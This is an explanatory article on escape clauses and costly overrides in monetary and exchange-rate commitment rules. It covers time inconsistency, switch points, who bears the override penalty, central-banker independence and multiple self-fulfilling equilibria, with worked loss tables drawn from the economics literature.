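# Escape clauses and costly overrides in commitment rules

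## What is an escape clause, and why would a rule need one?

An escape clause is a provision that lets a decision-maker set a rule aside in exceptional circumstances while the rule itself stays in force. Economists developed much of the theory with exchange rates in mind. Suppose a government promises to hold its currency at a fixed rate against that of a larger neighbour. Workers and firms believe the promise and agree on wages for the coming year. Then export orders collapse and the country falls into a severe recession. At the promised exchange rate, those wages are too high for firms to keep everyone on. Devaluing the currency would lower the real cost of labour at once, without anyone having to renegotiate a contract. If the promise allows no exceptions, the government must either accept the unemployment or break the promise. With an escape clause, it can devalue this once and then return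 to a fixed rate.

Such clauses are common in monetary policy. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, also mentions the suspension of a gold standard and the breach of a target for money growth. In each case, the reasoning is that discipline is good on the whole, but an unusually severe shock calls for some freedom to act.

It is less obvious why the government made a promise at all. Without a rule, a competent government that wanted the best for its citizens could still keep the currency steady in ordinary years and devalue in terrible ones.

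### Why a well-meaning government would tie its own hands

Milton Friedman argued for a fixed rate of money growth because policymakers know too little about the economy to steer it, as Haldane (1995) recounts in *Rules, Discretion and the United Kingdom's New Monetary Framework*. That argument applies only to unskilled policymakers. In *Rules and Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Dwyer sets out the standard argument for giving skilled ones discretion, which means letting them choose the best action each time, free of any earlier promise. Discretion could achieve whatever a good rule would, and could do better when conditions changed. Until 1977 economists who favoured rules had no good answer to this argument.

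*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the reply is wrong, because people act on what they expect the government to do. Suppose a society is best off with no houses on a certain flood plain. If people knew the government would never build dams there, nobody would choose to live there. But once houses are there, the government's best choice is to build dams, and people can work this out beforehand. So they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. The government makes the best choice in each situation it faces, but the plan that was best at the outset is no longer best when the time comes to act. Economists call this time inconsistency. Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but if a government allowed this, there would soon be few new inventions.

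Inflation is the example that made the idea famous. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the prices they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to prices, firms hire more, and unemployment falls. A government that finds unemployment too high therefore has a reason to create more inflation than people expect. Wage-setters know this and ask for higher wages to cover the inflation they expect, so the government has to produce that inflation just to keep employment where it was. This stops only when inflation is so high that raising it further would do more harm than good. At that point, inflation on average matches what wage-setters expect, so it produces no average gain in jobs.

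Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, rank three outcomes: cheating people who trust the rule is best, keeping the rule is second, and discretion is worst. But people who understand the government's motives will not keep trusting it, so the temptation to cheat moves the economy from the middle outcome to the worst. Besides jobs, Barro and Gordon point to public debt as a motive for cheating. The United States had about $1 trillion of debt outstanding in 1981, so one extra percentage point of surprise inflation would have cut the debt's real value by about $10 billion.

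This problem can arise even when the government is well-meaning and far-sighted. In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) stresses that it arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict. In *Rules versus Discretion*, Kocherlakota (2016) reopens the question of whether policy should stay close to rules set in advance, and reports that most academic macroeconomists by then agreed that it should.

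### Rigid rule, discretion and ideal rule compared

A small model makes the trade-off exact. Society's loss in a given year is

L = (k + e + u − p)² + p²

where p is the devaluation that the government chooses and e is the devaluation that people expected when they set wages. In Obstfeld's small open economy, with import prices fixed abroad, devaluation and inflation are the same thing, so p can stand for either. The shock u averages zero and has variance σ²; a positive u is bad news for employment. The constant k is the standing temptation, the amount by which employment falls short of what the government would like even in a normal year. Income taxes and unemployment benefits are the usual suspects. The first square is the cost of missing the employment target, the second the cost of inflation. (Obstfeld gives the two squares separate weights. Setting both to one keeps the algebra short.)

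The order of moves matters. People form e first, and only then does the shock arrive. The government sees it and picks p.

Under a rigid rule, one with no escape clause, p is always 0. If people believe the rule, e is also 0, and the loss is (k + u)², which averages k² + σ². Inflation adds nothing to the loss, but every shock affects employment in full.

Under discretion, the government takes e as given and picks the p that minimizes L. Each point of devaluation closes one point of the employment gap, and both terms of L are squares, so L is smallest when devaluation closes half the gap, at p = (k + e + u)/2. Wage-setters anticipate this choice. Averaging over shocks, they expect e = (k + e)/2, so e = k. The government therefore chooses p = k + u/2. This absorbs half of each shock, but it also produces average inflation of k, which doesn't raise employment because wage-setters have already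 allowed for it.

Suppose the government could bind itself to any formula for p before wages are set. A constant term would only add inflation, because people would build it into e and it would cancel out of the first square. The part that moves with u does not cancel, because nobody can foresee it. Offsetting a fraction a of each shock leaves an average loss of (1 − a)²σ² from employment and a²σ² from inflation. The sum is smallest when a is one half, so the ideal rule is p = u/2, with e = 0.

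In the last two columns of this table, k = 2, good and bad years are equally frequent, and shocks are 4 points in a turbulent economy and 2 points in a calm one.

| | Devaluation p | Expected e | Average loss | Shocks of ±4 | Shocks of ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | 0 | 0 | k² + σ² | 20 | 8 |
| Discretion | k + u/2 | k | 2k² + σ²/2 | 16 | 10 |
| Ideal rule | u/2 | 0 | k² + σ²/2 | 12 | 6 |

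Haubrich and Ritter (1996), in *Dynamic Commitment and Imperfect Policy Rules*, derive the same three losses with a general weight on inflation. Discretion is better than the rigid rule when σ² exceeds 2k², that is, when shocks are large relative to the temptation. When shocks are smaller, the rigid rule is better. Economists call this the trade-off between flexibility and credibility, which is how far others expect the government to follow the rule.

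The case for a rule depends entirely on k, because if k is zero, discretion gives exactly the ideal outcome. It is harder to say how large k is in practice. Dwyer found the existing estimates of the American monetary authority's incentives incompatible and inconclusive, and noted that ordinary politics may restrain a central bank about as well as a formal rule would. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, take the problem seriously because, they argue, pressure groups in a democracy constantly push central banks towards choices that upset what markets had been led to expect.

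The ideal rule is also hard to follow, which the table does not show. In good years, when u is negative, the government must raise the value of the currency and give up some employment. If u = −2, following the formula produces a loss of 2, while leaving the exchange rate alone would produce no loss. Yet a government that always skipped these revaluations would raise expected devaluation from 0 to half a point, wages would go up in bad years too, and the average loss would rise from 6 to 6.75. Barro and Gordon describe the restraint in good years as an investment in credibility, which helps in emergencies. The government is also tempted to break the rule every year, good or bad, because with e at 0 it can always reduce the loss by k²/2 if it devalues by k/2 more than the formula allows.

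By contrast, the temptation to break a rigid rule that people believe depends heavily on the shock u, because it equals (k + u)²/2. With k = 2, breaking the rule saves 2 in a year with no shock and 18 in a year with a shock of 4. Most of the loss from a rigid rule comes in a few terrible years. An escape clause that applied only in those years would recover much of that loss, though it would modestly raise what people expect.

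### Why nobody can write down every exception

An escape clause would be unnecessary if the ideal rule were available. Flood and Isard point out that if the shocks were well understood and visible to everyone, society could hold the central bank to the full formula and would gain nothing by leaving it any discretion.

Some disturbances recur often enough for a central bank to learn the right response and turn it into a rule. Flood and Isard contrast these with wars, commodity-price shocks, financial panics and inventions that change what an economy can do. They find the idea of committing beforehand to a response to such events far-fetched. Even a familiar type of event can be hard to write a rule for. After the stock market crash of October 1987, there was wide agreement that central banks should supply cash to the financial system, but nobody could say with confidence how much to leave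 there once share prices had settled at a lower level. Haubrich and Ritter observe that, unsurprisingly, the Federal Reserve Act, the law that founded the American central bank, mentions neither an oil crisis nor internet money. Carlson (1988) concludes only that if some destabilising events are unforeseeable, one cannot rule out discretion in advance.

Foresight would not be enough, because outsiders also have to check whether the exception really applied. Barro (1984) worries in *Rules versus Discretion* that people can easily confuse a legitimate exception with cheating, and that a policymaker will be inclined to blame high inflation on some emergency. He would therefore allow only a few well-defined exceptions, such as a major war, even though this gives up some useful flexibility.

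The model treats u as a draw from a distribution that everybody knows, but the best argument for escape clauses is that some shocks have no known distribution. Flood and Isard acknowledge this "uneasy tension" and suggest reading the model as one in which people are still learning what the shocks look like. The formulas are useful for judging the direction of effects, but the exact numbers are less reliable.

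### Trigger, amendment and override

A decision-maker can get out of a rule in several ways, which differ in who decides and what is left of the rule afterwards.

One is a trigger, a condition set in advance that must hold before anyone may set the rule aside. Dwyer's example is a central bank that must hit its announced target for money growth unless certain predetermined circumstances arise. Someone still has to judge whether they have arisen, and even "the economy is in recession" can be disputed. Obstfeld studies a pure trigger, a binding rule that keeps the exchange rate fixed while the shock stays within a band and permits discretion outside it. Such a rule often beats both a rigid peg and full discretion. But this result depends on someone being able to stop the government from devaluing when the shock is inside the band, since the government would like to devalue then too. Obstfeld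 concedes that a society with that power could do better still by imposing the ideal response outside the band instead of permitting discretion.

Another way out is an amendment, which changes the text of the rule and so applies to every later year. Kydland and Prescott wanted amendments to be slow. They suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, which would leave little room to react to immediate events, though they also spoke of making rules hard to change "in all but emergency situations". Dwyer notes that a rule legislators can revise is still worth something if they revise it rarely compared with the contracts people sign. But such a rule doesn't guarantee protection. Barro's example is the American Gold Standard Act, which in 1933 did little to protect people who held gold or had written contracts in it.

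The remaining way is to let the decision-maker override the rule and accept a penalty. No one has to define the emergency beforehand or certify it afterwards. The government looks at the shock and decides whether to devalue, and the text of the rule stays the same. The penalty might be lost political capital, as in Obstfeld's example, or, for central bankers, smaller bonuses and "endless Congressional testimony", as in Flood and Isard's. It can also be lost trust. In Barro and Gordon's model, the public distrusts a government for a period after it cheats, and fear of this is enough to sustain some rules, but not a promise of zero inflation, because the punishment comes a period later and the government discounts it.

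An override of this kind doesn't need a complete list of emergencies, since the government can use it for a war, a panic or something nobody had thought of. The penalty for using it keeps it from turning into plain discretion. That penalty has to be large enough to deter the government from using the override in an ordinary recession, but small enough that the government will still use it in a disaster.

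## How does the price of an override decide when a rule is broken and whether it is believed?

A government that faces a fixed penalty for breaking its rule will break it whenever doing so avoids damage greater than the penalty. Most of the theory follows from that comparison. But wage-setters can make the same comparison, and their conclusion changes how much damage the government can avoid by breaking the rule.

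### A simple rule mixed with discretion

Flood and Isard start with a rule simple enough for anyone to check afterwards, such as zero growth in the money supply. The central bank minimizes society's loss plus a fixed cost that it bears whenever it departs from the rule. They argue that, at a suitable cost, the bank will follow the rule after small shocks and override it after large ones. They treat a shock as large if its size, positive or negative, exceeds a single threshold, and write q for the probability that a shock is small.

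What people expect then depends on q. Flood and Isard work with money growth, but the algebra carries over to devaluation. If society weighs employment and inflation equally, the average devaluation in an override year is k/(1 + q), where k is again the standing temptation. Expected devaluation over all years is

e = (1 − q)k/(1 + q)

With q = 0 this is k, the result under discretion. Now let k = 1 and suppose the rule holds in 80% of years. Expected devaluation falls by 89%, from 1 to 0.11. It falls by more than 80% because the rule also makes the remaining devaluations smaller. Wage-setters who expect less devaluation ask for smaller raises, so the government has a smaller gap to close when it overrides the rule.

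Flood and Isard prove by example that the mixture can beat both a rigid rule and discretion. In their example, every shock between two limits is equally likely. With limits of −2 and +2 and k still at 1, the average annual loss is 2.33 under a rigid rule, 2.67 under discretion, and 2.06 under the best mixture, which keeps the rule in about 62% of years. The ideal rule's loss is 1.67. In this example, the rigid rule does best if the temptation is at least as large as the largest shock. Even when shocks are far larger than the temptation, the mixture beats discretion as long as k is positive.

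They warn that this does not justify announcing a rule and then not taking it seriously, as they think some countries had done. *Simple Rules, Discretion and Monetary Policy* (Flood and Isard, 1989), a companion paper, covers how to set the rule's parameters when everybody knows that the central bank will sometimes resort to discretion.

But a fixed penalty can't produce the symmetric behaviour that the example above assumes. The best symmetric threshold in that example is 1.24 in each direction. At u = +1.24, employment is 2.47 short of what the government wants, and an override would save 3.06. At u = −1.24, the good shock exactly cancels the temptation and the expected devaluation, so employment is on target and an override would save nothing. A penalty of 3.06 would make the government override after bad shocks beyond the threshold, but no good shock in this example is large enough to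 make it override.

In 1990, Susanne Lohmann, an economist then at the International Monetary Fund, published a correction to Flood and Isard. In her own 1992 model, the government's calculation determines the threshold. The model also includes a central banker, so it is easier to follow once the calculation is clear for a government acting alone.

### The switch point

Society's loss is again L = (k + e + u − p)² + p², so the employment gap that the government faces is k + e + u. If it keeps the rule, the loss is the whole gap squared. If it overrides, it closes half the gap, as under discretion, and the loss is half of the gap squared. An override therefore saves the other half, and the government overrides when

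(k + e + u)²/2 ≥ c

where c is the price of an override, measured in the same units as the loss. The switch point is the size of shock at which the two sides are equal. There is one for bad shocks, at u = √(2c) − k − e, and one for good shocks, at u = −√(2c) − k − e.

The gap a government will tolerate grows with the square root of the penalty, so doubling that tolerance requires a penalty four times as large. In the formula, the temptation and the expected devaluation add to a bad shock and offset a good one, so a good shock must be much larger to make a government revalue than a bad shock must be to make it devalue.

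The price also affects expectations. Expected devaluation e is the average of p over all years, counting zero for the years in which the rule holds. When a higher price prevents some devaluations, e falls, which narrows the gap in every remaining year and reduces the saving from an override. Conversely, if people expect frequent overrides, wages rise, the gap widens, and overrides become worth their price. For some values of c, more than one level of e is self-fulfilling.

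In an example economy with k = 1, 80% of years have no shock, 10% have a bad shock of +4, and 10% have a good shock of −4. The benchmark losses are 4.2 for a rigid rule, 3.6 for discretion and 2.6 for the ideal rule.

The outcome at a given price can be found by guessing when the government overrides, calculating e, and checking the guess. If c = 3, one guess is that the government overrides after either shock but not in a normal year. It then devalues by (5 + e)/2 after the bad shock and by (e − 3)/2 after the good one, where the negative value means a revaluation. Each shock has a probability of 0.1, so e = 0.1 × (1 + e), or about 0.11. With that value of e, an override reduces the loss by 0.62 in a normal year, 13.06 after the bad shock and 4.17 after the good one. Only the last two are above 3, so the guess was right. The average loss is 0.8 × 1.23 + 0.1 × 13.06 + 0.1 × 4.17, or 2.71.

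The next table repeats this for four prices. Its last column adds the price, averaged over all years, for the case where society bears it.

| Price c | When the government overrides | Expected e | Saving at u = 0 | Saving at u = +4 | Saving at u = −4 | Average loss | Loss plus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Every year | 1.00 | 2.00 | 18.00 | 2.00 | 3.60 | 4.10 |
| 3 | At +4 and −4 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 13.06 | 4.17 | 2.71 | 3.31 |
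| 5 | At +4 only | 0.26 | 0.80 | 13.85 | 3.75 | 3.41 | 3.91 |
| 20 | Never | 0.00 | 0.50 | 12.50 | 4.50 | 4.20 | 4.20 |

At a price of 0.5, the rule has no effect. The government gains from overriding it even in a normal year, and wage-setters know this, so the result is the same as under discretion. At a price of 20, the government never uses the escape clause, because overriding would save it only 12.5 even in a terrible year. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) argues that central banks failed to activate an escape clause quickly in the 2008 financial crisis, and that this made the recession deeper and longer. That is one economist's judgement, and he doesn't try to measure the price the banks would have faced for an override.

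When the price rises from 3 to 5, the government breaks the rule half as often, in 10% of years instead of 20%, yet expected devaluation more than doubles, from 0.11 to 0.26. At a price of 3, revaluations in good years partly offset devaluations in bad ones. At 5, the revaluations stop because each would save the government less than the price of an override, and only the devaluations are left. People who care about the average value of the currency therefore need to know in which direction the government breaks the rule, as well as how often. If political reasons kept a government from ever revaluing, it would produce the results in the third row even at a price of 3.

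Still, the clause with a penalty of 5 does better than either a rigid rule or discretion, so the penalty doesn't have to be exact to be useful. In this economy, any penalty between about 2.4 and 3.7 leads to the same behaviour as a penalty of 3. This helps because Flood and Isard doubt that anyone can calculate the right penalty and suspect that society will have to find it by experiment.

### Who should bear the price

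The government's decision to override depends only on the penalty it would bear itself, but whether the clause is good for society also depends on the losses an override imposes on everyone else. A private penalty, such as a lost bonus or a lost election, falls on the decision-maker alone. If the penalty is instead damage to the whole economy, it adds to society's loss.

The last column of the table shows how much this matters. With a private penalty of 3, the average loss is 2.71, close to the ideal. If society bears the penalty, which is imposed in one year out of five, the total loss is 3.31, still better than under discretion. If the social penalty is 5, the total is 3.91, and society would do better with no rule. A purely private penalty can be anywhere from 2.4 to 3.7 without affecting the result, but a social one should be as low in that range as possible.

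Flood and Isard note that in their example it makes little difference whether society imposes the cost of an override on itself, perhaps through an expensive change to its institutions, or on the central bank. This holds for the decision to override if the central bank counts society's costs as its own. For simplicity, they assume that the cost falls on the bank and that society as a whole loses nothing. They say they find the best cost under either assumption in companion work.

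Because c is measured in units of society's loss, the size of a private penalty depends on how the person facing it weighs their career against the public interest. The prospect of losing office may be a heavy penalty for a minister with twenty years of politics ahead and almost none for one about to retire. The same formal sanction can therefore put two governments in different rows of the table. Flood and Isard want central bankers whose preferences resemble society's, so that they override when society would gain enough from it, whereas Kenneth Rogoff had proposed nearly the opposite.

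### A central banker whom the government can overrule

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the small model, this banker minimizes (k + e + u − p)² + wp², with w greater than 1. The banker sees less benefit in surprise inflation, so expected devaluation falls from k to k/w. But the banker also responds less to shocks, offsetting only a fraction 1/(1 + w) of each one when society would prefer half, so employment swings too much when shocks are large.

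Rogoff concluded that the ideal weight is large but finite. In the table's economy, a weight of 1 gives discretion and a loss of 3.6, while an infinite weight gives the rigid rule and a loss of 4.2. The best weight is about 2, with a loss of 3.03. Eijffinger and Schaling (1995), in *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy*, worked out that the best degree of central bank independence is higher in countries where unemployment is naturally high and surprise inflation brings larger benefits, and lower where productivity shocks vary more. The same trade-off between temptation and shocks determines whether a rigid rule or discretion is better.

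Rogoff recalls that referees in the 1980s raised an obvious objection to the proposal. A government that appointed the banker could also dismiss the banker as soon as a surprise devaluation would help, so they thought it could end the central bank's independence whenever it liked. Rogoff answered that even removable barriers create friction, and that this friction could be enough.

In Lohmann's 1992 model, the government appoints a conservative central banker but can overrule or dismiss that banker at a cost c. An infinite cost gives Rogoff's fully independent banker, and a cost of zero gives discretion. Lohmann focused on the costs between these extremes.

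Wage-setters first form their expectations, then the shock arrives, and then the banker proposes a devaluation. The government compares this with the devaluation it would choose itself. If the difference is worth more than c to the government, it overrules the banker and imposes its own choice. Otherwise it accepts the proposal. All of this is common knowledge, so the banker can work out in advance which proposals the government will accept.

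Suppose the banker weighs inflation nine times as heavily as employment, and the government's price for overruling is 0.5. In the economy of the table, expected devaluation is then 0.22. In a normal year the banker devalues by 0.12. The government would prefer 0.61, but overruling would gain it only 0.48, less than the price, so it accepts. After a bad shock of +4, the banker would like to devalue by 0.52 and the government by 2.61. If the banker chose 0.52, the government would overrule and devalue by 2.61. The banker therefore proposes 2.11, where overruling would gain the government exactly 0.5, no more than the price, so the government accepts. After a good shock, the same reasoning gives a revaluation of 0.89, between the 0.28 the banker wants and the 1.39 the government wants.

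So the banker gives way in extreme states, and only as far as necessary. In ordinary years, each extra point of the employment gap moves the exchange rate by a tenth of a point. Once the threat of being overruled starts to bind, each extra point moves it by half a point, as it would if the government were in charge.

The override is never used, because there is always a proposal that the banker prefers to being overruled and that the government will tolerate. Geraats (2007), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, derives the same result in a related model. The government leaves the banker alone as long as half the squared difference between the inflation rates they want is no more than the cost of overriding. Geraats calls this range the region of independence, and it widens as the cost rises. The result assumes that the government holds back when it is exactly indifferent and that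 the banker knows what the government wants. If the banker were unsure, overrides could happen.

The average loss in the example is 2.82, which is lower than either part of the arrangement achieves alone. The same banker with complete independence would bring a loss of 3.64, and a bare rule with an override price of 0.5 brings 3.60. Nobody ever pays the 0.5, so it hardly matters whether the cost is private or social. A bare rule with a price of 3 brings a slightly lower loss, 2.71, but only if the penalty is wholly private. If society bears it, the loss is 3.31, and the arrangement with the banker is clearly better.

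A record with no overrides is hard to interpret. The price of an override may be so high that the government could never use its power, or the threat of one may be enough to make the central bank give way beforehand. Geraats mentions the Bank of Japan's decision on 18 January 2007 not to raise its interest rate, which many observers took as a surrender to political pressure, although no minister had overruled the bank. In Geraats's model, such pressure also makes average inflation higher than the banker would have chosen without the threat.

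### Where the penalty comes from

These models take c as given, but in practice someone has to impose it, and a government that creates a central bank by passing a law can usually abolish it by passing another. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, asks what makes such an institution hold.

A country that has adopted the US dollar can't carry out a surprise devaluation, because it would first have to create a currency and a central bank, and prices would adjust in the meantime. Most monetary institutions have no such practical protection. According to Lohmann, governments are deterred from breaking them by an audience cost, which is the punishment they can expect from people who are watching. The institution makes a violation easy for those people to recognize. A politician can claim that the press misquoted a vague promise, but has no such excuse after dismissing a central banker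 for refusing an order, and such dismissals tend to be front-page news.

Lohmann lists several audiences that can punish a government for an override: voters can remove it, wage-setters can demand higher raises because they expect inflation, investors can move their money abroad, and other governments can stop cooperating on unrelated matters. By the test of the previous pages, only removal by voters is close to a private penalty. Higher wage demands and capital flight hurt the whole country, as does lost reputation, which Geraats uses to mean higher expected inflation in later years. A country that relies on these reactions to discipline its government therefore bears much of the harm itself.

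The audiences also differ in what they can understand. When Germany reunified, its central bank, the Bundesbank, set interest rates to suit German conditions. France had tied its currency to Germany's, so it had to follow a monetary policy that did not fit its own economy. Lohmann thinks a French devaluation might have been justified. But French voters would not have understood the explanation, and the government feared them more than economists. Millions of voters can coordinate on a simple punishment for a visible event, but hardly on a punishment with a list of exceptions.

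A small expert audience can excuse some breaches of a rule. From 1973 the Bundesbank announced a target for money growth every year, and it regularly missed. Each time it explained why to the bankers, unions and academics who followed it closely, and in Lohmann's account its reputation did not suffer. But such an audience may be too small to punish a government much for breaking a rule.

Ideally, an audience would penalize overrides heavily in ordinary years and not at all in real emergencies. In the table's economy, suppose the penalty is 3 in a normal year and zero after a shock of +4 or −4. The government then behaves as it does under a flat penalty of 3, and the loss is 2.71. This is slightly above the ideal 2.6 because the government, once free to act, still adds something for the temptation k. The penalty is never actually imposed, so the result is the same whether it is private or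 social. This assumes that the audience can tell a real emergency from a pretext.

Since no single audience is ideal, Lohmann suggests that good institutions combine several. The German public punished inflation but took no interest in how the Bundesbank was organized. The state governments cared little about inflation but guarded their right to appoint most of the bank's council. Germany reorganized its central bank in 1957 and again in 1992, and each change brought the federal government delays and political trouble. Lohmann stresses that these burdens fell on the politicians and not on the economy, as a private penalty should.

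Flood and Isard add that people must be able to see when an override has happened. Most countries that set targets for money growth in the 1970s and 1980s gave ranges instead of single figures. Some switched between measures of money, and some targeted several measures at once. Parliaments could question their central bankers freely, but it is hard to discipline someone for breaking a vague rule. Flood and Isard expect that if the rule were clear, public questioning alone might keep overrides rare.

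The audience theory may explain too much. The International Monetary Fund lends to governments on condition that they carry out agreed reforms, and governments often fail to do so. Lohmann suggests that the breaches may be excused exceptions of the kind a flexible commitment should allow, or that the Fund may have no audience that cares enough to punish them. The arrangement works if the first explanation is right and fails if the second is, but both predict frequent breaches. Telling them apart would require measuring the punishments that follow justified and unjustified breaches.

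### How strongly to commit

If governments can choose their audience, they can choose the price of an override when they make the promise. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) examines what price they would choose and ranks fixed exchange rates by how hard they are to leave. A peg that the government openly plans to review is a weak commitment. Adding a promise not to print money to cover the budget deficit makes it stronger, as in Israel's stabilization programme of 1985. A law that requires foreign reserves behind the currency, which Argentina passed in 1991, is stronger still. Fully adopting the dollar is close to the extreme, but the paper points out that a government could reverse even that, just as governments left the gold standard.

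Their model has two types of government: a dependable type that suffers a cost if it breaks its promise, and a type that doesn't. Both make the same announcement, and the public can't tell which type is in office. The dependable type first decides how strongly to commit. A stronger commitment persuades more people but raises the cost of going back on it. Then the pressure to devalue becomes known, people form expectations, and the government acts. The dependable type devalues when the pressure exceeds a switch point, which again rises with the square root of the cost.

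When all levels of pressure up to some maximum are equally likely, the government either commits as strongly as it can or doesn't commit at all, though under other distributions it may choose something in between. It is more likely to commit if the public already thinks it is dependable and if the range of possible pressures is narrow.

The condition that Cukierman and colleagues derive implies that a government should commit only if its chance of keeping the promise is above 3/(2(1 + a)), where a is the probability that the public assigns to the government being the dependable type. A government that everyone trusts (a = 1) should commit only if it expects to keep its word in more than 75% of cases. The threshold rises to about 86% if a is three quarters. It reaches 100% if a is one half, so the government should not commit at all.

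A higher reneging cost has an ambiguous effect, since it makes a stronger commitment possible but also increases the loss if things go badly. When the pressures are equally likely, a small increase from zero makes commitment less attractive, because the government will still break its promise often and now incurs a cost when it does. A further increase helps only once the cost is high enough to prevent most breaches. A weak penalty can therefore be worse for a dependable government than no penalty.

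Cukierman and colleagues use this to explain why countries with high inflation had not rushed to adopt the dollar. They think governments in economies exposed to large foreign shocks doubted that they could keep the promise and did not want to face the consequences of breaking it. They find this more likely than the usual explanation, that governments wanted to keep the revenue from printing money, because a country that succeeds in stabilizing prices collects only about 1% of national income this way, which seems too little to explain the reluctance. Governments will therefore make strong commitments mainly when they are already fairly sure of keeping them, and by then they may no longer need such commitments.

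### When to commit

In the models so far, the government chooses its rule once, before any shock arrives. Haubrich and Ritter (1995) object in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* that real governments choose while events are under way, and that a government that doesn't commit this year can still commit next year. For this reason, they call the escape-clause models of Flood and Isard and of Lohmann comparatively static.

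Commitment to a rule can be treated like an investment that a firm can't reverse. A firm that builds a factory today loses the chance to wait and see, which has value. Similarly, a government that binds itself to a simple rule gives up the option of using discretion now and adopting the rule later. On this view, it should commit only if the rule's advantage over discretion is greater than the value of that option.

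In Haubrich and Ritter's numerical example, the government decides each year, after seeing that year's shock, whether to bind itself permanently to a rule. If it had to choose once and for all between the rule and discretion, it would choose the rule whatever the current shock. Because it can wait, it commits only if the shock is between −1.02 and +1.02, and prefers discretion about 30% of the time. When the variance of the shocks is a tenth higher, the range narrows to ±0.957 and the government prefers discretion about 35% of the time.

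This is a fair objection, but in the example the delay before commitment is brief. The shocks there are independent from one year to the next, so a government with a 30% chance of waiting each year has about a 0.25% chance of waiting five years in a row.

The argument is stronger when the government can later leave the rule at a cost, because waiting is then valuable both before and after adopting it. A government without a rule puts off adopting one, and a government with a rule puts off abandoning it, even in years when discretion would serve it better. Two countries facing identical conditions may therefore follow different policies because of what happened to them years before. Haubrich and Ritter consider a government that abandons its rule and would face a cost to commit again. An override under an escape clause is a smaller step, because the rule is still in force the following year,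 so a government should be willing to use an override sooner than it would abandon the rule. How much sooner depends on whether people believe it will return to the rule.

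## Can the right to override leave a rule worse than a rigid one?

An override can leave a rule worse than a rigid one, even when the government is competent and the penalty is the one theory recommends. Obstfeld showed that under the same penalty, a government may mostly keep the rule or mostly break it, depending on what wage-setters expect.

Suppose wage-setters begin to expect more devaluation, for whatever reason. They ask for higher wages, which raise unemployment at the promised exchange rate even in a year without a shock. An override would now bring more relief, but the penalty for using it has not changed. The switch point therefore falls, and the government devalues after smaller shocks than before. Devaluations become more frequent and larger, as wage-setters expected.

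### Two outcomes at the same price

The example economy again has k = 1, with no shock in 80% of years, a shock of +4 in 10%, and a shock of −4 in the other 10%. This time, an override carries a private penalty of 2.2.

| When wage-setters expect overrides | Expected e | Saving at u = 0 | Saving at u = +4 | Saving at u = −4 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At +4 and −4 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 13.06 | 4.17 | 2.71 |
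| At 0 and +4 | 1.18 | 2.38 | 19.11 | 1.65 | 4.15 |

Both expectations are self-fulfilling. The first row shows the outcome already described for a price of 3. It also holds at a price of 2.2 because an override in a normal year would save only 0.62.

In the second row, wage-setters expect the government to devalue in normal years too. It then devalues by (1 + e)/2 in a normal year and by (5 + e)/2 after the bad shock, so e = 0.8 × (1 + e)/2 + 0.1 × (5 + e)/2, which gives 1.18. With those wages, an override in a normal year saves 2.38, which is more than 2.2, so the government devalues. After the good shock, a revaluation would save only 1.65, so the government leaves the exchange rate alone.

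The average loss of 4.15 is worse than the 3.6 under discretion and barely better than the 4.2 under a rigid rule. If society bears the penalty, which the government now incurs in 90% of years, the total loss is 6.13, far worse than under discretion or a rigid rule.

The second outcome is worse than discretion because, as with a penalty of 5, the penalty prevents revaluations after good shocks but doesn't prevent any devaluations. Expected devaluation therefore rises above its level of 1 under discretion. Obstfeld notes the same possibility in his own model.

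The tipping point between the two outcomes is an expected devaluation of about 1.10, because the government then saves exactly 2.2 by overriding in a normal year. If a rumour raised expectations from 0.11 to 0.5, the government would still keep the rule in normal years, and expectations would fall back. Expectations would have to rise much more to reach the bad outcome. The model doesn't explain what could cause such a rise, but in a 1996 revision of his paper Obstfeld writes that a switch from one outcome to the other may look like a sudden speculative attack.

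A penalty of 3 removes the second outcome. If wage-setters expected a devaluation of 1.18, an override in a normal year would save 2.38, which is less than the penalty. The government would therefore devalue only after the bad shock, and the average devaluation over all years would be 0.31. Once wage-setters lowered their expectations to 0.31, the government would also revalue after good shocks, which would bring the average down to 0.13. Further rounds of adjusting expectations would bring it to 0.11.

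The problem is easy to fix in this economy, because penalties of 2.2 and 3 lead to the same behaviour when people trust the rule. It is harder to fix in Obstfeld's examples, and he concludes that the correct penalty is necessary for a good result but not sufficient.

### Obstfeld's four cases

In Obstfeld's examples, shocks range from −3% to +3%, and small ones are the most likely. The penalty for revaluing is so high that the government never does it. Obstfeld thought this was realistic because nobody at the time considered the Italian lira likely to be revalued against the German mark. He finds the switch point that would be best for society and sets the penalty for devaluing that would produce it if people expected it. He then looks for other expectations that would also prove correct under the same penalty.

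The cases differ in two parameters. One is the temptation k, measured by the size of the surprise devaluation needed to raise employment to its target in a normal year. The other is the share of the employment gap that the government closes when it overrides, which Obstfeld calls its propensity to accommodate. In the small model this share is one half.

Obstfeld measures each loss by how much larger the shocks would have to be to do equal harm under the ideal rule. A loss of 0.256, for example, is equivalent to a 25.6% increase in the shocks' standard deviation. These losses are comparable only between economies with the same share. He does not print every figure in the table below, but the rest follow from his formulas.

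| Case | k | Share of gap closed | Chance of devaluation | Expected devaluation | Loss with clause | Loss, rigid rule | Loss, discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | 0.5 | 31% | 0.4% | 0.256 | 0.414 | 0.323 |
| 2, best | 0.75% | 0.9 | 35% | 0.96% | 1.365 | 2.162 | 4.895 |
| 2, other | 0.75% | 0.9 | 52% | 1.5% | 1.504 | 2.162 | 4.895 |
| 3, best | 1.5% | 0.9 | 13.5% | 0.48% | 1.902 | 2.162 | 10.66 |
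| 3, other | 1.5% | 0.9 | 44.6% | 1.75% | 2.653 | 2.162 | 10.66 |
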